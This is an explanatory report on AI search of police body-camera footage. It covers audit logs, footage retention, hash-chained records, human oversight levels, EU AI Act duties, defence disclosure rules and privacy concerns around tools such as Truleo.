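Suppose a woman complains that an officer pointed a pistol at her, but the department's search for drawn weapons that month found no clip of it. The model may have scored the clip too low, a reviewer may have opened it and overlooked the pistol, or the instructions may have covered only weapons that officers fired. The department can tell these explanations apart if it has kept the items in the table.

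| Item | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|
| The query or instructions, with the definition of a relevant clip | Whether the search covered this kind of event |
| The model version and settings, such as frames per second | Whether the same software gives the same result again |
| The threshold, with the date of each change | Why the clip fell below it |
| The score of every clip, flagged or not | How close the clip came to being flagged |
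| Each reviewer's name, first answer and final answer | Whether a person saw the clip and rejected it |
| The footage | Whether the decision was right |

Apart from the footage, these records take up little space. At 100 bytes a clip, the scores for all 53.3 million clips in a petabyte would fit in 5.3 gigabytes, so there is little reason to save only the scores of flagged clips. Keeping the model can be harder. A department can store a copy of an open model, but a company may withdraw a model it hosts, and then nobody can repeat the search.

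OmniEye stores the model's output for every clip, but its log leaves out some of what an investigator would need. Keita and colleagues designed the log to record changes, such as a corrected field, and the search agent's answers. A reviewer who watches a clip, sees nothing and moves on hasn't changed anything, so the clip may later look unopened. In the firearm example described earlier, the log entry lists the six clips that the agent re-examined but not the three candidates it left unchecked, which anyone looking for a miss would want to see first.

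### Deleting unflagged footage

Princeton Engineering reports a 90-day limit on keeping footage, with an exception for investigations, so flagged footage is more likely to be kept. Once a clip has been deleted, a log may still show that it scored 0.04, but nobody can check whether the score was right.

Deletion can also make the model look better than it was. If the department in the worked example kept the 20,880 flagged clips and deleted the rest, the only relevant clips left in the archive would be the 900 the model had found. Someone who later tested the model on that archive would measure its recall as 100 percent instead of 90.

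A department can avoid this by drawing its audit sample before the deadline and keeping it. The 109-hour sample described earlier would take up about 245 gigabytes, compared with nearly 19 terabytes for the whole archive. Another auditor could then check the original estimate or test a newer model on the same clips.

The sample would almost certainly not include the clip that the woman with the complaint needs. She needs the department to keep all its footage for at least as long as it accepts complaints, or to save the footage from her encounter as soon as she complains. Keeping everything for longer costs more and prolongs the intrusion on everyone else the cameras recorded.

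The retention rule should also cover the index. Transcripts, descriptions and embeddings are so small that a department could easily keep them for years after deleting the video. People in the footage would then remain searchable, and nobody could check a disputed description against the recording.

### How OmniEye links its records

OmniEye protects its records with a *hash*, a fixed-length number that software calculates from a piece of data. Even a tiny change to the data almost certainly produces a completely different hash. For each clip i in a recording, the system calculates

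hᵢ = SHA256(f, i, oᵢ, tᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, f is the hash of the video file, oᵢ is the model's raw output, tᵢ is the time the system stored the record, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's hash. In the first record, a fixed starting value replaces hᵢ₋₁. The table shows three records with invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Record | Model's output | Previous hash | Own hash |
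|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officer talks in a doorway | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 1 | Man holds a dark object | 7c1e | a94b |
| 2 | Officer walks to the car | a94b | 52d0 |

Suppose someone changes record 1 to "Man holds a phone". Its hash becomes e3f8, but record 2 still contains the old hash, a94b, so the check fails at that link. Deleting record 1 also breaks the chain, because record 2 would then follow a record whose hash is 7c1e.

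A more careful forger could change record 1, put e3f8 into record 2 and recalculate record 2's own hash, so that the three records matched again. Removing record 2 would also go unnoticed, because no later record contains its hash. Keita and colleagues don't describe a digital signature or a copy of the latest hash held outside the department, either of which would make such changes much harder to hide. If a court or an independent monitor had received 52d0 the day the system created it, anyone could later see that the chain no longer ended with that value.

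The published formula also leaves out the model version and the instructions. OmniEye has a field for its engine version, but someone could change that field without breaking the chain. A department that wants to prove which model and query produced a result should include both in the hash.

Corrections go into a second chain that covers the whole system. An officer can correct, add, reject or accept a field, and the software saves the old value, the new value, a note and the officer's identity. It shows the current version by applying the corrections to the original output in order. Keita and colleagues say that an officer can't later deny having made a correction. This is true only if the login system and the people who run it are reliable, because someone with full control of the software could create an entry under another person's name.

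Even a perfect chain of custody shows only that nobody has altered the record since the system made it. If the model failed to recognize a pistol in the footage, the record preserves that mistake. It can show a court what the software reported, but someone still has to watch the clip to find out what happened.

### Three conditions for police use

In their study of UK footage, Mustafa and Husain propose three conditions for using AI to review police video. People must be able to trace each claim to the footage (traceability), see where the system fails (failure visibility) and contest what it reports (contestability). They present these as design goals and didn't test whether people using their system can do these things.

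To contest a claim, a person first has to know that AI produced it. They also need the section of footage it is based on, the model version, the output log and the error rates for that kind of recording. A defence solicitor could ask for these, and an officer could check a transcript against the recording. But the police hold the footage, the outputs and the logs, so automated review mainly strengthens the side that already has more evidence. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that they consulted a police partner but no affected communities, civil liberties experts or defence lawyers.

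They also propose two readiness levels:

- *Assistive*: a person checks the output before relying on it.
- *Verify*: a person checks every output that anyone uses against its source.

The definitions are similar, but examples clarify the difference. Mustafa and Husain place KnifeHunter, a system UK police already use, at the Assistive level. An officer uploads a photograph of a seized knife and gets a ranked list from a catalogue of 543 types. An analyst can compare the knife with the suggested match, which is only a lead. Body-camera review belongs at the Verify level because a false description of an event could enter a case file as fact. Under the proposal, its output shouldn't inform an arrest or a disciplinary finding without independent human and legal review.

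Checking every output can take a lot of time. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long London trial in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video. If software reported one event a minute and each took 30 seconds to check, the checks would take 6,106 hours, half as long as watching all the video. The Verify level covers only the outputs that someone uses, so if people used one event in 20, the checks would take 305 hours. Mustafa and Husain concede that verification may shift the workload instead of reducing it, and they didn't measure how long it takes or how many errors people catch.

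Mustafa and Husain warn that a link to the footage may also make a wrong output look as if someone has already checked it. A log of whether the reviewer played the clip, and for how long, would at least show when nobody played it.

The more serious objection is that neither level addresses the relevant clips that the model missed, because even reviewers who check every flagged clip never see them. Traceability doesn't help either when the claim is that something didn't happen. A report that an officer drew a weapon can link to ten seconds of video, but a report that no officer drew one during an eight-hour shift has to be checked against all eight hours.

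The failure visibility condition comes closest to covering misses, because the scores that Mustafa and Husain report for long or noisy recordings count missed events. But those scores come from 27 selected recordings. To apply the condition to its own archive, a department would have to check "nothing found" results with an audit sample.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* systems, including many that police use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the human oversight rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification and several kinds of police work. For AI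 in products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The same dates apply to the duties of organisations using high-risk systems, so none of the high-risk duties described below binds a police force yet.

The European Commission's *Article 14* will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to stop the system. The article will also bar anyone from acting on a biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt police from this two-person rule where they consider it disproportionate.

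According to the Act's explanatory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two people may be the operator, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two confirmations automatically. A log of two confirmations can't show whether both people looked carefully or the second just trusted the first. The rule also covers only matches the system reports, so it can prevent a wrongful accusation but won't help find someone the system failed to recognise.

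The European Commission's *Article 26* deals with *post-remote biometric identification*, which includes searching recorded video for a person by their face or another physical feature. To look for a particular suspect or convicted person, police will need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They can get it beforehand or within 48 hours. They won't need it to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search.

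Police may never use such a system in an untargeted way, without a link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. They may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position only on the system's output. They must document each use in the police file and report annually to the authorities that oversee data protection and the AI market.

These rules apply only to searches that identify people. A search of the same footage could fall under them if it looked for everyone who attended a protest, but not if it looked for drawn weapons and identified nobody. Whether the weapons search counts as high-risk depends on what the police use it for.

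For all high-risk systems, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require the organisation using the system to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It sets no minimum period for the footage. A police force that deleted video after 90 days could comply with this rule and still have three months of logs that nobody could check against the footage. A separate EU directive on police data already requires forces to log when someone consults or changes personal data, which would help show whether a reviewer opened a disputed clip.

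The Act also requires developers to declare their system's accuracy in its instructions. That figure can come from the developer's own tests, so it may be a poor guide to how much a search missed in a particular archive. Article 26 requires organisations to use and monitor the system according to those instructions. A developer could therefore make regular audits of unflagged footage a legal duty for its customers by writing them into the instructions.

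### Disclosure to the defence in the United States and the UK

The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires US prosecutors to give the defence favourable evidence that could affect the verdict or sentence. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the court held that this includes evidence known only to the police. An unwatched clip is a difficult case, because the police possess it but nobody knows what it shows. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure also lets defendants inspect items the government holds that are material to preparing their defence. A defence lawyer could use it to request unflagged footage from the relevant time and place, and perhaps the model's scores.

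A defense lawyer has to request the video before the police department deletes it. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that failing to preserve potentially useful evidence violates the constitutional right to due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Routine deletion after 90 days would usually be hard to challenge on that basis, although some states give defendants more protection.

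US evidence rules matter mainly when a party relies on the machine's output itself. If a model finds a clip and the jury watches it, the clip is the evidence, and the lawyers can argue about what it shows. If a prosecutor instead says that software searched 4,000 hours of video and found no sign of a second attacker, that claim depends on the software's recall. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 allows a party to authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process gives accurate results. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which is not in force but would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the reliability standard for expert testimony.

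In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the accused. Under the Act's code of practice, investigators should pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. These duties apply whether or not the police use AI.

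The Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure allow investigators to use search terms and samples when a digital collection is too large to read in full. Investigators should record the method, who used it and when. The prosecution will usually share its search terms with the defence and invite suggestions. The same practice would suit video well, because a defence lawyer might think of a query that the police had no reason to try, such as one for every clip in which an officer's hand covers the lens.

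None of these European, US or UK rules requires an estimate of what a search missed. A court could still ask for one when a party relies on a search that found nothing, as courts sometimes do in disputes over document searches.

### Truleo and people who are not under suspicion

Most people recorded in a police video archive are not suspected of anything, but software that searches the whole archive examines them too. Truleo, a US company, sells software that transcribes body-camera recordings and flags incidents for supervisors. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) reported that 28 police departments used it, including New York City's.

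Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues evaluated Truleo's safeguards and its risks to civil liberties in *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* (2025). They support automated review in principle, because body-camera footage is the largest collection of data on policing and departments have barely used it to improve how officers work. But they worry the technology will never achieve its potential while police alone control the recordings. They also found that departments increasingly use body cameras for investigations, although cities had bought them to hold officers to account.

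Heydari and colleagues recommend that a democratic body authorise the software before police use it, that the public have a continuing say in its design and operation, and that independent researchers test its claimed benefits. Independent tests are needed because, although Fox News reported company data showing that use of force fell by 36 percent at one department that used Truleo, force can fall for many other reasons, such as new training or a quieter year. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded Heydari and colleagues' evaluation.

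One argument for searching all police body-camera footage is that people now watch very little of it. In Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, Michael White of Arizona State University, who leads another evaluation of Truleo, says that departments, communities and prosecutors often review less than 5 percent of footage. If they review only arrests and complaints, they will miss misconduct against people who were never arrested and are afraid to complain. The undocumented stops that Voigt and colleagues studied in New York are an example, because when an officer files no report, there is little record of the stop except the video.

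The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* describes a Washington State University laboratory that analysed thousands of hours of footage and found that encounters were more likely to end without violence when officers explained what was happening. This finding could be useful for training, although officers may also explain more when an encounter is already calm.

One objection to these tools concerns bystanders. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University where several of the evaluation's authors work, points out that cameras record people who did not expect to become part of a police record. Once software has transcribed their conversations, the police can search for a resident's name as easily as for an officer's insults. The R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* warns that without clear limits, such tools could come to be used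 for state surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union told Fox News that AI is no substitute for community review of officers' behaviour. Seattle's police ended their Truleo pilot after reactions to reports about it.

The Policing Project wants clear rules that prevent police from turning accountability tools into surveillance tools. A complete log of queries would make these rules much easier to enforce. The log would have to include ordinary searches as well as changes to records, so that an outside auditor could see whether a department that claimed to be looking for officers' use of force had also searched for a protester.

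The organisation also wants software to remove personal details, such as addresses and phone numbers, before reviewers see the footage. This works well for research on how officers speak. In a complaint, however, those details may identify the right house or witness, so an investigator would need a controlled way to recover them. Redaction software also makes mistakes. OmniEye is designed to flag too many clips when it prepares footage for public release, which is sensible because an unnecessary blur is easier to fix than a published address.

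Heydari and colleagues argue that body-camera footage is "civic data" that belongs to the public, and that researchers and oversight bodies should be able to use it. Outsiders could then look for what a department's own search missed. But wider access would let more strangers see people at some of the worst moments of their lives. A city could limit that exposure by giving a few independent auditors supervised access to a random sample, without letting them copy the footage.
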